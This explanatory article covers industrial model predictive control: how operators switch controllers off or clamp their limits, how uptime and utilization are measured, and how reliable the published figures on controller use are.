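# Why plant operators switch off advanced process control

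## How a plant's control layers work and who can switch them off

Advanced process control (APC) is software that sits above the simple controllers in an industrial plant, such as a refinery, chemical plant or paper mill. Each simple controller holds a flow, temperature or pressure at a set value, called its setpoint, and APC adjusts many setpoints at once. Most APC is model predictive control (MPC), which uses a mathematical model of the process to predict where each measurement is heading and then calculates a coordinated set of setpoint changes. MPC began in refineries and power plants in the 1970s. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) counted 4,542 applications, 1,985 of them in refining, from figures that vendors supplied in 1999. Badgwell was at Rice University when he and Qin collected the figures, but had joined Aspen Technology, one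 of those vendors, by the time the survey appeared.

The operator, who runs a process unit from the control room during a shift, can switch all of this off. Operators often do so when the controller makes a move they don't understand. For example, the controller may start to cut the feed rate to the unit when nothing looks wrong at the front end and nobody asked for a cut. Its display shows only tables of numbers to explain the move, so the operator switches it off and restores the feed by hand. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) warns that operators may do this each time they do not understand the control actions, and may then leave the controller off for the rest of the shift. Its writers include employees of Honeywell, which sells MPC, and Saudi Aramco, which uses it.

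A feed cut of this kind happened at the Burnaby Refinery in British Columbia, on a unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues traced it through 32 hours of data in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (2021). The cause lay far downstream, in a distillation column called the de-ethanizer. Steam to that column had climbed for several hours, the pressure drop across it surged, and the controller cut the feed to the whole unit. Plant engineers thought that a lighter crude oil and a build-up of ethane had started it. The paper doesn't mention anyone switching the controller off, but the case shows that the reason for a controller's action can lie far from the reading that alarms an operator.

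### From the valve to the optimizer

A simplified de-ethanizer, with invented numbers, illustrates the control layers. Liquid feed enters a tall column fitted with trays. Steam heats the liquid at the bottom, vapor rises through the trays and carries the ethane out of the top, and the heavier product leaves at the bottom. If there is too little steam, ethane stays in the product, but if there is too much, vapor rises so fast that it holds liquid on the trays. The pressure drop across the column then climbs, which is the usual warning that the column is about to flood and stop separating.

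At the lowest level, a regulatory loop moves the steam valve. About once a second, a small controller compares the measured steam flow with its setpoint and opens or closes the valve to remove the difference. It nearly always uses the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) algorithm, which responds to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. A second loop does the same for the feed. When only these loops are running, the operator controls the column by typing in setpoints. Kern points out in *Advanced process control* that operators have always done multivariable control this way, trading one setpoint against another from experience. He sells an alternative to MPC, but this history is not disputed.

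MPC writes new setpoints to both loops about once a minute, so the operator no longer types them in. It can perform no better than the loops do, so Darby, Harmse and Nikolaou, in *MPC*, list the design of those loops among the things a successful project has to get right.

Three kinds of variable make up the controller's problem:

- A manipulated variable (MV) is something the controller may move. Here the MVs are the steam setpoint and the feed setpoint.
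- A controlled variable (CV) is something it must keep at a target or between limits, such as the ethane left in the product and the pressure drop.
- A disturbance variable (DV) is a measurement that affects the column but that the controller cannot change, for instance the temperature of the incoming feed.

Manipulated variables (MVs) and controlled variables (CVs) each have a high and a low limit. MV limits are hard, so the controller never writes a setpoint outside them. CV limits are softer, because the controller can affect a CV only by adjusting the MVs. When no combination of moves satisfies every CV limit, the software relaxes the lowest-ranked ones first.

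The top layer inside a typical industrial MPC is the steady-state optimizer. It picks the most profitable steady operating point within the limits, ignoring how the column gets there. Some plants add slower optimizers above the MPC. Qin and Badgwell's diagram of a typical plant has an hourly optimizer for each unit and a daily one for the whole site.

### One cycle of the controller

Everything the controller computes depends on a model, which engineers usually build by stepping each MV up and down and recording what the CVs do. Seborg and colleagues (2011), in *Model Predictive Control*, a textbook chapter, work through a simple case. After a one-unit step in the MV, the CV does nothing for three minutes. It has risen by 0.32 at the fourth minute, by 1.86 at the tenth and by 4.97 at the eightieth, on its way to a final change of 5. That final change per unit of MV is the gain. For the example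 column, suppose the gains are these:

| Effect on | 1 t/h more feed | 1 t/h more steam |
|---|---|---|
| Ethane in product (percentage points) | +0.02 | −0.4 |
| Pressure drop (kPa) | +0.2 | +2 |

The controller starts each cycle by reading the current value of every MV, CV and DV, along with a status flag that shows whether each instrument is working.

Next the controller corrects its prediction. If the model predicted 0.7 percent ethane and the analyzer reads 0.8, the controller adds the difference, 0.1 percentage points, to every future prediction of ethane. This assumes that whatever caused the error will persist unchanged. The assumption is crude, but it stops a slightly wrong model from leaving the column permanently off target.

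After correcting its prediction, the controller determines which part of the column it can control in that minute. It includes a CV only if the measurement is good and the operator has enabled it. If the steam valve is wide open, the controller can only lower the steam setpoint.

Then the steady-state optimizer solves for targets. Let *f* be the change in feed and *s* the change in steam, both in tonnes per hour, and suppose that an extra tonne of feed earns $30 while a tonne of steam costs $20. The ethane stands at 0.8 percent against a limit of 1.0, and the pressure drop at 20 kPa against a limit of 28. The optimizer has to maximize 30*f* − 20*s* subject to two conditions:

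- ethane: 0.02*f* − 0.4*s* ≤ 0.2
- pressure drop: 0.2*f* + 2*s* ≤ 8

The solution is 30 t/h more feed and 1 t/h more steam, which is worth $880 an hour and puts both CVs exactly on their limits. In linear programming, the usual method here, the best point lies at a corner where limits meet. Elnawawi and colleagues note that the number of CVs at their limits equals the number of MVs still free to move. Burnaby's controller solves the same kind of problem with 64 CVs and 44 inputs (MVs and disturbances).

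If a lighter feed then raises the ethane by 0.3 points, more steam would remove the extra ethane, but the pressure drop is already at its limit. The new solution therefore adds half a tonne of steam and cuts the feed by five tonnes. Nothing has broken, but an operator watching only the feed sees an unexplained cut.

Once the column's steady-state targets are set, the controller computes a sequence of future moves that brings the predicted CVs to those targets while penalizing limit violations and, in many products, large or abrupt moves. It sends only the first move, as new setpoints for the steam and feed loops. A minute later it reads the plant again, discards the remaining moves and computes a new sequence. Engineers call this a receding horizon.

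### What the operator can do about it

The operator has four ways to intervene, and they differ a good deal in how much of the controller survives.

- Switch the whole controller off. The regulatory loops go on holding their last setpoints, and the operator enters new ones.
- Drop one variable. If the operator drops the pressure drop, the controller stops respecting that limit. If the operator drops the steam, only the feed remains to manage both CVs. Forbes and colleagues caution that a large controller may then move its other MVs in ways nobody expected, even if the moves are correct.
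- Change a limit. Raising the feed's low limit to its present value prevents any further cut, though in the lighter-feed case one of the two CV limits must then give way. Setting the high and low limits almost together, known as clamping, leaves the controller switched on with next to nothing to do.
- Put a regulatory loop in manual and move the steam valve directly. The MPC can no longer use that MV and, as Qin and Badgwell describe, treats it as one more disturbance.

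The software can also switch itself off. According to Qin and Badgwell's survey, controllers from Aspen Technology and Honeywell shut off immediately if they lost the measurement of a critical controlled variable (CV).

Boder writes in *Switching off* that operators on most sites have the final say over whether to use APC. He runs an APC consultancy and has an interest in controllers staying on, so his account of how freely operators can turn them off is fairly credible. He says most plants also let operators change limits and drop non-critical variables, while a few lock the limits and leave operators an on/off switch and a handful of essential settings.

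One good reason to give operators this much authority is that the software can miss a faulty instrument. The products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed generally caught an instrument that failed outright, but not one that drifted while still giving plausible readings. If an ethane analyzer read 0.3 points low, the controller would keep sending off-specification product to the tank, even though its calculations were correct. An operator can catch the error by comparing the analyzer's reading with a laboratory sample.

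The model is also reliable only in conditions like those of the tests used to build it. Start-ups, equipment failures and power dips mostly fall outside that range. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* says that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations, so operators still need to know the process. They also have to be able to take over, and the layered design makes that fairly safe because the loops underneath keep working when the MPC is off. Elnawawi and colleagues, drawing on an earlier textbook, say this design is deliberate. In their account, the industry trusts operators with a great deal of autonomy and puts MPC in a supervisory position so that operators can remove it if it behaves erratically.

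Some sites may involve operators more directly. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* describes operators who check the output of MPC and optimizers and then implement it themselves, to reduce the risks of full automation. In the automatic cycle above, by contrast, operators consent by leaving the controller on.

### Why the controller runs close to the limits

Steadier control makes money mainly through what it allows a plant to do, and earns little by itself. Qin and Badgwell trace this argument to the first published MPC applications in the 1970s.

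If the ethane swings by 0.3 points either side of its average under manual control, the operator has to aim for 0.7 percent to stay within the 1.0 percent limit. A controller that holds the swings to 0.1 points can aim for 0.9 percent. With the gains in the table, raising the target by 0.2 points saves half a tonne of steam an hour, or allows ten tonnes an hour of extra feed if the pressure drop permits. The early results that Qin and Badgwell cite include a benefit of $150,000 a year from drawing more light product off one refinery column, a figure that comes from the method's own developers.

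Operators could in principle do the same, but Kern observes that they keep the process farther from its limits and adjust it less often than automation does, which reduces capacity or yield or wastes energy. Holding a plant against five or ten limits at once is very hard by hand, whereas a controller recalculates every minute the point where those limits meet. Boder compares the controller to cruise control set at 69 mph on a 70 mph motorway.

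Operators dislike losing slack, as a driver does by going from 60 to 69. If a slug of light feed arrives when the column is already at its pressure-drop limit, the operator has less time to notice and less room to correct than at the old, wasteful setting. Engineers can leave a margin between the limit and actual flooding, but the operator has to trust both their setting and the instrument's reading. The plant earns the extra profit over a year, while whoever is on shift has to deal with a flooded column. An operator can restore the old margin in a few seconds by lowering the pressure-drop limit, and the controller will still show as switched on.

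## Measuring whether an advanced controller is in use

The most common measure of use, the service factor, counts the hours for which a controller is on. A plant can therefore report a high figure for a controller that operators have left with almost nothing to do. The formula is short:

service factor = hours switched on ÷ hours available to run

A controller's service factor is the percentage of time it is on, so a controller that is on for 648 hours of a 720-hour month has a service factor of 90 percent. Kern (2016), in *The unfinished business of multivariable control*, wrote that most sites still relied on this number alone. Kern has a rival product and so has a reason to criticize how the industry measures MPC, but Kozub (2002), then at Shell, also called service factor the most frequently used statistic, in *Controller Performance Monitoring and Diagnosis. Industrial Perspective*.

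An engineer can use a spreadsheet to calculate how much of the time a single regulatory loop is in service. CEP (2020), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, suggests scoring each point in a week of one-minute data as 1 if the loop is in service and 0 if it isn't, then averaging the scores. It rates anything above 90 percent as good and anything below 50 percent as poor, except for loops that a plant needs only in certain situations. The scoring has to use the loop's status as well as its mode, because a loop that sends its output to a second loop can stay in automatic while the second loop isn't using that output.

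### Choices hidden in the percentage

The percentage depends on which hours count as "available". Suppose the unit was shut for 120 of the 720 hours and the controller ran for 540. Dividing by calendar hours gives 75 percent, and dividing by the hours the unit ran gives 90 percent. Start-up hours are harder to classify. Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, note that plants don't usually run MPC during start-up and shutdown, so counting those hours lowers the figure even if no operator has rejected the controller. Both worked for Honeywell, which sells monitoring software.

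A site's average also depends on which controllers it counts. If eight controllers run 95 percent of the time and the site has abandoned two others, the average is 95 percent, but including the abandoned two lowers it to 76 percent. Kern suspects that the high values sites typically report would fall a good deal if they counted abandoned controllers.

The definition of "on" varies just as much. Kozub found no consistent way of calculating uptime for multivariable controllers. Some sites took a weighted average over the CVs and MVs, while in extreme cases a site looked only at the master switch and ignored how many variables were inactive. A patent, *Performance monitoring of advanced process control systems*, uses "service factor" for a different ratio, the number of variables the controller is currently manipulating divided by the number available to it. By that definition, a controller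 that is on all month but manipulates only three of its ten available MVs has a service factor of 30 percent.

Average uptime also depends on how the MVs are weighted. If an operator drops one MV out of ten, a plain average falls by 10 points. If that MV is the feed rate and engineers have given it half the total weight, the average falls by 50 points. Either method is defensible. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* quotes average uptimes of 86 percent from Shell and 77 percent from a Solomon study of ethylene plants, but these are comparable only if both were calculated in the same way.

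The service factor is still useful, because a low value is nearly always worth investigating. Kozub says that for individual loops the cause is often a faulty instrument, valve or piece of equipment. A high value is much weaker evidence that the controller is working well. *Measuring multivariable controller performance*, an article by the automation vendor Valmet, likens judging a controller by its service factor to judging an employee by how long the office light is on.

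### How clamping leaves a controller on and idle

Operators usually have a sensible reason for clamping. Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024) explain in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* that operators tighten limits temporarily to steady part of the plant during a disturbance, and should restore them afterwards. If they forget, the controller stays restricted.

The de-ethanizer from the previous section illustrates how this builds up. On Monday night the feed pump runs hot, so the operator caps the feed at its current rate. Mechanics fix the pump on Tuesday, but nobody raises the cap. On Wednesday another operator distrusts the ethane analyzer and limits the steam to within 0.1 t/h of its current flow until the laboratory checks a sample. The laboratory result agrees with the analyzer, but the steam limits stay in place. On Thursday a third operator, annoyed by an unexplained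 feed cut, raises the feed's low limit almost to the cap.

The controller still writes setpoints every minute, but they hardly change. With the same prices and gains as before, the best improvement it can find shrinks like this:

| Limits in force | Best gain available | Service factor |
|---|---|---|
| As designed | $880/h | 100% |
| Feed capped at its present rate | $10/h | 100% |
| Feed capped, steam held within 0.1 t/h | $2/h | 100% |

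Once the feed can't rise, the only profitable move left is to cut steam by half a tonne, and the steam limits prevent most of that cut. Raising the feed's low limit doesn't reduce the calculated profit, since the optimizer was already trying to increase the feed. But it stops the controller from cutting the feed, which is its main way of relieving the column when a lighter feed arrives.

Boder saw the end result of this process on a refinery's catalytic cracking unit. One large optimizer ran above several controllers, which covered the reactor, the regenerator, the debutanizer and other distillation columns. When the refinery called him in, the optimizer had been off for quite a while. He found that operators had gradually clamped most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, as well as many of the CVs, which in such a scheme can include product analyses, valve positions and pressure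 drops. This left the optimizer almost no freedom.

He calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers, in petrochemicals as well as refining, and describes it as a return to "setpoint control". The operators were in effect running the unit by hand, entering each setpoint as a pair of limits. It is unclear from his account whether they clamped the variables because the optimizer behaved badly, or whether the optimizer became pointless because they had clamped the variables.

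Other vendors describe the same pattern. Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (2008), by two employees of the monitoring-software company Matrikon, reports that engineers quite often find a controller in use with tightened limits on its critical MVs, and attributes this to either poor performance or poor training. Desborough and Miller write that a surprisingly high number of controllers are so constrained that the system is "essentially open-loop", meaning that measurements no longer lead to corrections. All of these people earn money from finding or repairing such controllers, so their claims about how common clamping is need checking against other evidence. There is much less doubt that clamping happens, because Vargan and colleagues found operators doing it in a refinery's own data.

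### Effective utilization and the trouble with counting limits

Oil & Gas Journal proposes a measure called effective utilization, which captures how much freedom the controller has relative to what it could have. Engineers can calculate it for each variable over any period, combine the results with weights and allow for the time when the unit is down. In its simplest form, with equal weights:

effective utilization = service factor × share of MVs free to move

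If the controller that was on for 648 of 720 hours had 3 of its 10 MVs free for all of that time, its effective utilization was 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 percent. If the number of free MVs varies during the month, the same calculation can be done in MV-hours. In this example, three free MVs for 648 hours make 1,944 of a possible 7,200 MV-hours.

Deciding what "free" means is difficult. The optimizer settles at a corner where limits meet, as it did for the de-ethanizer, and those limits can belong to MVs as well as CVs. If a controller has ten MVs and three CVs at their limits, the best point normally leaves three MVs free and the other seven at their own limits, even if no operator has changed a limit.

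Kozub describes a real case that looks like this, recorded over about two weeks of routine operation of a commercial MPC with 18 CVs and 10 MVs. The number of free MVs moved mainly between two, three and five, and was most often three. A naive count would put utilization at about 30 percent and suggest heavy clamping. Kozub doesn't say who set the limits. He thought the controller might be larger than necessary. He also worried that the number of free MVs changed faster than the plant's economics plausibly could, which he saw as a sign of an unstable optimizer.

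An MV at a limit is therefore not proof of clamping. Someone has to compare the operator's limit with the equipment's. If the steam valve is fully open at 16 t/h and the limit is 16, the controller is using all the available steam. If the limit is 13, an operator has probably narrowed the controller's range. Suppose that, of the seven MVs at limits in the invented example, four are at equipment limits and three are at tighter limits set by an operator. Operators have then clamped only three of the ten MVs, so the controller's effective utilization is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent. The figure of 27 percent is correct only if operators imposed all seven limits.

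Vargan and colleagues, one of whom works for the refiner Slovnaft, built a tool that makes this comparison. They applied it to a distillation column in a catalytic cracking unit, where a Honeywell controller handles 47 variables. The tool stores the limits from the controller's technical documentation and the limits operators have currently set. It solves a copy of the controller's steady-state problem and identifies which limits constrain the solution. For each one, it calculates a Lagrange multiplier, which is how much the best achievable result would improve per unit that the limit is relaxed.

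At one hour in a 48-hour record, eight of the column's 58 limits were active. The researchers set one aside because its variable was already outside its soft limit. Four of the remaining seven matched the documentation, so the tool advised leaving them alone. Operators had tightened the other three. They restored one of these after 12 hours, and the paper recommends looking more closely at the other two.

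Those three limits differed from the documented values by only 0.28 to 1.83 percent. Differences that small would hardly have changed a measure based on the width of the operating range, yet all three limits constrained the controller because it was driving the process toward exactly that part of the range. But an operator can remove half of an MV's range without immediate loss if the controller doesn't need that half.

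The multiplier on the de-ethanizer's feed cap is $29 per tonne, because another tonne would earn $30 and need $1 of extra steam to keep the ethane within its limit. The optimizer would have added 30 tonnes per hour, so the cap costs $870 an hour, which is the drop from $880 to $10 in the table. Desborough and Miller list this kind of cost, calculated for the limits on MVs, among the measures of whether an operator is using a controller effectively. But the multiplier alone can't identify a clamp, because a pump at full capacity can have just as large a multiplier as a cap an operator has forgotten.

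The documents can be wrong too. Heat exchangers foul over time, so a tighter limit than the original design may be correct. A mismatch is therefore a reason for an engineer to ask the operators about it. The Slovak study covers two days on one column, so it demonstrates a method but provides little evidence of how often operators forget to restore a limit.

Canney, of Aspen Technology, writes in *A Metric for Monitoring Mpc Optimization Strategy* that the active limits in an MPC may change often but its main operating strategies rarely do, and that users find subtle changes in strategy hard to spot. A limit that has become active for the first time in months is therefore worth questioning even before anyone has checked the documents.

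### Kern's metrics and the effect of a bonus

Kern was working for the refiner Tesoro when he first published measures of MPC use, as Kern (2005), in *Online monitoring of multivariable control utilization and benefits*. He has since extended the list. Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls*, which he wrote, recommends four:

- Service factor, to show when a controller is off.
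- MV utilization, based on how much the controller actually moves each MV.
- MV benefits, which converts that movement into dollars.
- Loop interventions, a count of the changes operators make by hand.

He measures MVs because CVs respond to too many other things. If the ethane in the product becomes steadier, the cause may be the controller, a steadier feed or a repaired valve. A record of MV moves contains only what the controller did. *APC Metrics*, a page by his company, APC Performance, compares an MV to a truck, which does work only when it is moving.

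Movement of the manipulated variables (MVs) can understate use when an optimizer has already reached the best operating limits. A feed setpoint held at the pump's full capacity doesn't move, but it is making as much money as it can. Movement can also be worthless. Valmet describes variables that swing between their bounds because someone set the bounds too close together. MV movement is better evidence than an on/off flag, but an engineer still needs to know why an MV isn't moving. Kern interprets low utilization as evidence for controllers with fewer variables, a design he also promotes.

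For his fourth measure, Kern (2020), in *Understanding multi-variable control (and industry’s missing advance process control metric)*, counts every setpoint, output and mode change operators make at a console and ranks the 25 loops that needed the most. If operators keep adjusting the same group of loops, they are probably doing by hand what a controller should be doing, whether that controller is off, clamped or was never built. He would like the industry to adopt an hourly guideline for interventions, as it has for alarms.

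This count can miss clamping. His list leaves out changes to an MPC's limits, so an operator who clamps a controller and then leaves a calm unit alone will produce a low count that looks healthy. Valmet instead counts each time an operator turns a variable on or off or changes a limit. It combines that count with the operating range left to each variable and the number of variables at their limits, which comes closer to detecting a clamp.

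The choice of measure matters more when pay depends on it. Desborough and Miller report that plants often tie individual compensation directly to performance indicators, and they say a good metric should not encourage game-playing. They don't describe a plant that paid a bonus on service factor, but such a bonus would probably encourage clamping. An operator who distrusts a controller can stop its unwanted moves by switching it off or clamping it, and only switching it off loses part of the bonus. The switch-off also appears in the monthly report, which may lead an engineer to find out what is wrong. If the operator clamps the controller instead, the report still shows it as on, and the fault that caused the distrust can go unrepaired.

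## How often model predictive controllers are off

Published figures for how often MPCs run vary widely. At the high end, Shell reportedly found an average uptime of 86 percent. At the low end, McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* reports that companies have activated or optimized less than 10 percent of their installed controllers "in some cases". Almost everyone who has offered a figure sells controllers, monitoring software or advice, and the figures circulate without the details needed to check them.

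| Figure | Year | Sample | Meaning of "on" or "off" | Who counted, and what they sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as 30% of controllers inoperative, and a similar number clamped | 2002 | Not stated | Not defined | Desborough and Miller of Honeywell, which sold MPC and monitoring software |
| 86% average uptime | 2002 or earlier | A Shell survey, size not stated | Not defined | Shell, which uses MPC and sells its own; relayed by Oil & Gas Journal |
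| 77% average uptime | 2002 or earlier | Ethylene plants, number not stated | Not defined | Solomon, which sells benchmarking studies; relayed by Oil & Gas Journal |
| 25% fail within months, another 40% within about three years | 2006 | Not stated | "Fail", not defined | Oil & Gas Journal, in an article by an executive of Matrikon, which sold monitoring software |
| Less than 10% activated or optimized "in some cases" | Undated | Not stated | Either on or "optimized" | McKinsey, which sells consulting |
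| Under 15% earn money that regulatory control could not | – | None; a guess | Profit, whether or not the controller is on | Kern, who has a rival product |

Other writers give no number. Ford (2009), in *APC — Productivity Tool or Shelfware?*, wrote that a "large, bothersome portion" of commissioned MPCs had fallen into disuse and that the list was growing daily. He worked for Maverick Technologies, and his advice to plants included hiring consultants to install and maintain controllers. Kern (2016) wrote that most installed MPCs performed poorly, by which he meant clamped MVs, weakened control action and many variables out of service.

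### Where the figures come from

The 30 percent figure for controllers switched off and the matching figure for clamping come from one sentence Desborough and Miller wrote for a 2001 conference in Tucson. They had just reported that almost 30 percent of the PID loops they sampled were not under automatic control, and they called the situation in MPC "equally acute". They give no sample, date or reference for the MPC figures.

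Desborough and Miller's paper describes several rounds of data collection but doesn't connect any of them to the figure. In April 1998 Honeywell staff visited eight customer sites and interviewed more than twenty managers, engineers and technicians. That autumn the company sent out a 200-question survey and received about 35 replies from control engineers. A typical engineer in Honeywell's data looked after about six APC applications, so 35 engineers could have reported on some 220, which would have been a useful sample. But they don't say that anyone asked which controllers were on. The engineers who replied wanted a monitoring product that dealt with PID loops first and MPC later, and Honeywell's large automated samples were of PID loops.

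The figure of "as many as 30%" most likely comes from the experience of two people who had talked to many plants, so it is some evidence but not a measurement. It is also an upper limit, and quoting it as an average changes its meaning. Honeywell had reasons both to overstate and to understate it. High figures help sell monitoring software, but Honeywell also sold MPC, and few companies want to announce that customers have stopped using their product. I would trust the figure less if it came from a firm that sold only monitoring.

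The two uptime averages come less directly from their original sources. Oil & Gas Journal printed them in 2006 in an article by David Shook, Matrikon's chief technical officer. He took both from a 2002 article in *Petroleum Technology Quarterly* by den Bakker, Seppala and Snoeren, so they were at least four years old when he described Shell's as recent. The Solomon figure is third-hand in his article. Shook doesn't give the number of controllers, the period or the definition of uptime, and his wording doesn't make clear whether Shell surveyed only its own plants. Both averages can be traced publicly to the 2002 article, but later accounts that draw on it omit the details of the sample.

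Practitioners argued about Solomon's work on advanced control at the time. Friedman opened *Solomon Associates' advanced process control survey* by saying that measuring the benefits of APC is as important as it is difficult. He is a consultant who develops software for estimating product properties, which many advanced controllers rely on. Gregory Martin debated the survey with him in print, and a reader joined in through Hydrocarbon Processing's *Letters To the Editor*. It is unclear whether this survey is the ethylene study that produced the 77 percent figure.

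Shook's failure rates have no source at all. He describes four paths that a controller can take after commissioning:

- 25 percent fail within months.
- 40 percent fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring.
- 25 percent keep delivering reduced benefits, with good support but no monitoring.
- 10 percent deliver increased benefits, with adequate support and online monitoring.

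Benefits grow only on the path that requires a product like Matrikon's. The percentages are round and add up to 100, which suggests they are an illustration drawn from experience more than a count.

The words "in some cases" show that McKinsey's figure describes the worst cases. The figure also combines two conditions, activated and optimized, so a controller that runs all month but hasn't been retuned for years might count as activated only or as neither, depending on how the consultants applied those terms. Their article covers mines, smelters and power stations as well as chemicals, and it doesn't restrict "advanced process control" to MPC. It also lists utilization below 80 percent as a warning sign, so the consultants evidently think a company can exceed that.

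### How 86 percent uptime and 30 percent off can both be true

An uptime average is a share of hours, while Desborough and Miller's figure is a share of controllers. An average of 86 percent could mean that every controller is off for about one hour in seven, or that 14 controllers in every hundred are permanently off and the rest never stop. The first might only reflect operators taking over during disturbances, while the second means that somebody has given up on those 14 controllers.

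Clamped controllers also count as on, so a site could have 30 percent of its controllers clamped and still report 100 percent uptime.

The treatment of abandoned controllers matters most. Suppose an industry has installed 100 controllers. Operators have abandoned 30 and clamped another 30, leaving 40 that work as intended. Suppose too that the 70 still in use are on for 86 percent of the available hours. Then the same industry can produce any of these figures:

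| What the survey counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Hours on, leaving out abandoned controllers | 86% |
| Hours on, for all 100 controllers | 60% |
| Hours on and free to act, for all 100 controllers | 34% |

Shook's article shows the same gap. If 65 of every 100 controllers fail within three years and the other 35 run 86 percent of the time, average uptime across all 100 is 30 percent. The true figure would be higher, because he also says that plants often recommission controllers they have shut off and that many start a project much like the original within five years. Even so, the 86 percent average and his failure rates can hardly describe the same controllers. Either Shell left the failed controllers out of its survey or it had far fewer of them.

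If the two surveys instead included every abandoned controller, an average uptime of 77 percent would mean that at most 23 percent were permanently off, and only if the rest never stopped. If the rest ran 95 percent of the time, about 19 percent would be off. The same calculation for Shell's 86 percent gives about 10 percent. Both results are consistent with a ceiling of 30 percent for the process industries as a whole.

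The samples probably differed in quality too. Shell develops and sells its own MPC software, and Ford accepted that many companies, particularly large refiners, keep large trained staffs to keep their controllers working. One of Shell's ethylene plants, at Deer Park in Texas, has controllers on its 12 pyrolysis furnaces and on the downstream compressors and distillation columns. *Implementation of Unit-Wide Advanced Process Control in An Ethylene Plant* (2008) reports "very high uptime numbers" there, with the control staying on even while operators move furnaces between states. Because it's a conference paper about a success with Shell's own software, it shows what a well-staffed site can achieve but is weak evidence about the average site.

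Honeywell's staff dealt with a wider range of plants, including paper mills. Desborough and Miller note that many plants have no dedicated control engineer. If a controller develops a fault at such a plant, there may be nobody to repair it, so it would not be surprising if the rate of use were lower across Honeywell's customers than across Shell's.

The clamping half of the Honeywell figure is harder to trust than the other half. An MV can be at its limit without being clamped, as Kozub's example showed, and Desborough and Miller don't say how they distinguished a controller at its limits from one that operators had made useless.

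### Why installation counts can't show use

Vendors' counts of installed controllers run into the thousands, but they don't show how many of those controllers are running. Qin and Badgwell compiled the best-known total, 4,542, from vendors' answers. They wanted to describe the state of the technology, so they didn't need to know whether each controller was on.

Vendors count the controllers they have delivered, but they may not hear when a night shift turns one off for good. They also have no reason to subtract it from their total, so a cumulative count of 1,000 stays at 1,000 whether operators are using 900 of those controllers or 300. Replacements can even inflate the count, since a plant that abandons a controller and buys a new one five years later may appear twice.

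Writers have nevertheless treated such totals as evidence of use. Oil & Gas Journal's *The future of advanced process control promises more benefits and sustained value*, published in April 2003, claimed that more than 5,000 applications were "currently in service", with an average benefit roughly equal to a 3 to 5 percent increase in capacity. Five years later, two Matrikon employees writing in the same journal said only that more than 5,000 applications "exist", and cited Qin and Badgwell. If 30 percent of 5,000 applications were off, 1,500 would exist without being in service.

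Even the number of controllers installed is uncertain. Desborough and Miller used an earlier edition of the same vendor survey to estimate that there were 2,000 to 3,000 worldwide, when the market was growing by about 18 percent a year. If 30 percent of those were switched off, that would be 600 to 900 controllers.

A vendor's count of installed controllers can include ones that operators don't use. McKinsey describes a North American pulp and paper mill that had bought modern equipment and advanced controllers, but most operators had little faith in the controllers and ran the mill by hand. Several of the controllers had never worked properly because nobody had finished setting them up, and critical sensors had never been calibrated.

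Asking users instead of vendors helps only if the questions are about running time. Kano and Ogawa, in *The State of the Art in Advanced Chemical Process Control in Japan*, report a 2009 questionnaire to companies belonging to a Japanese industry and university committee. For MPC with linear models, the 19 answers were:

| Level of application | Answers |
|---|---|
| Standardized, and always applied where necessary | 4 |
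| Applied but not standardized | 6 |
| Applied sometimes | 6 |
| Not applied | 3 |

That 16 of the 19 companies used MPC at least sometimes is good evidence that it had become an ordinary tool in Japan. But Kano and Ogawa's questionnaire graded how widely a company applied each method, and a company could give the top grade while half its controllers were off. They also counted 54 linear MPCs at Mitsubishi Chemical's Mizushima plant, but this too is a count of installed controllers. In *Recent Development of Process Control Technology through Industry-University Collaboration in Japan*, Kano (2010) concluded from the questionnaire that companies had implemented MPC widely and successfully, but that maintaining it remained a major problem.

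### Kern, Friedman and how many controllers pay

Kern estimates that under 15 percent of installed MPCs earn money that regulatory control could not. His estimate is about profit, so it can't be compared directly with uptime figures. A controller can be on, unclamped and profitable, and he still wouldn't count it if regulatory control would have earned the same money.

On the de-ethanizer from the earlier sections, MPC produced an improvement worth $880 an hour. If two or three well-designed simple loops could have captured $800 of that, the MPC's own contribution is $80. If they could have captured all of it, the contribution is zero, and the controller belongs in Kern's 85 percent. Testing this on a real plant would require running the unit both ways with the same feed and prices, and taking as much care over the simple loops as over the MPC. Vendors usually compare MPC with how the unit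 ran before the project, which makes MPC look better because the old loops were often badly tuned.

Simple control could plausibly capture a good deal of the benefit of MPC. Ford argues that one MV usually dominates the control of a given CV, so the controller tends to use that MV regardless of its cost. He adds that the most profitable corner usually depends on limits that operators set on the MVs, or on how far a valve can open, and that any well-designed advanced scheme would have pushed the plant to the same corner. Kern's case for controllers with fewer variables also supports this view. Both men made a living from alternatives to large MPCs, and neither supports the argument with a measured comparison.

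Friedman published a reply to Kern. He says he had written several articles and editorials warning about the failure rate of APC applications, including one in January 2006, so he and Kern agreed that many controllers fail. It was still unclear how much benefit the surviving ones provide, and Friedman's remark that benefits are difficult to measure applies to any estimate, high or low.

Desborough and Miller's figures give a rough idea of how strong Kern's claim is. Even at their highest, they put 30 controllers in a hundred off and 30 clamped, which leaves 40 on and free to act. For only 15 to earn anything extra, at least 25 of those 40 would have to add nothing that regulatory control couldn't. That is possible on simple units, where a few loops handle nearly all the control. It is much harder to believe for a large refinery unit with dozens of interacting limits, where holding the best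 corner by simpler means would take a lot of engineering. Kern's number is best read as an opinion about how often companies buy MPC for jobs that don't need it.

### Evidence since 2020

The most promising recent source is a benchmarking study by Solomon Associates. It began in 2016, when a large refining and chemicals group asked Solomon to assess the control systems at 17 of its sites, and then encouraged other companies to take part. Solomon's *Solomon launches worldwide automation study to help plant operators improve automation* (2017) names Shell among the companies that saw the value of such a comparison. According to Solomon's *PCS Study Value and Participation Grow with Client and Partner Feedback*, the study covers advanced controllers, regulatory control, alarms, analyzers and staffing, and produced further results for 2021.

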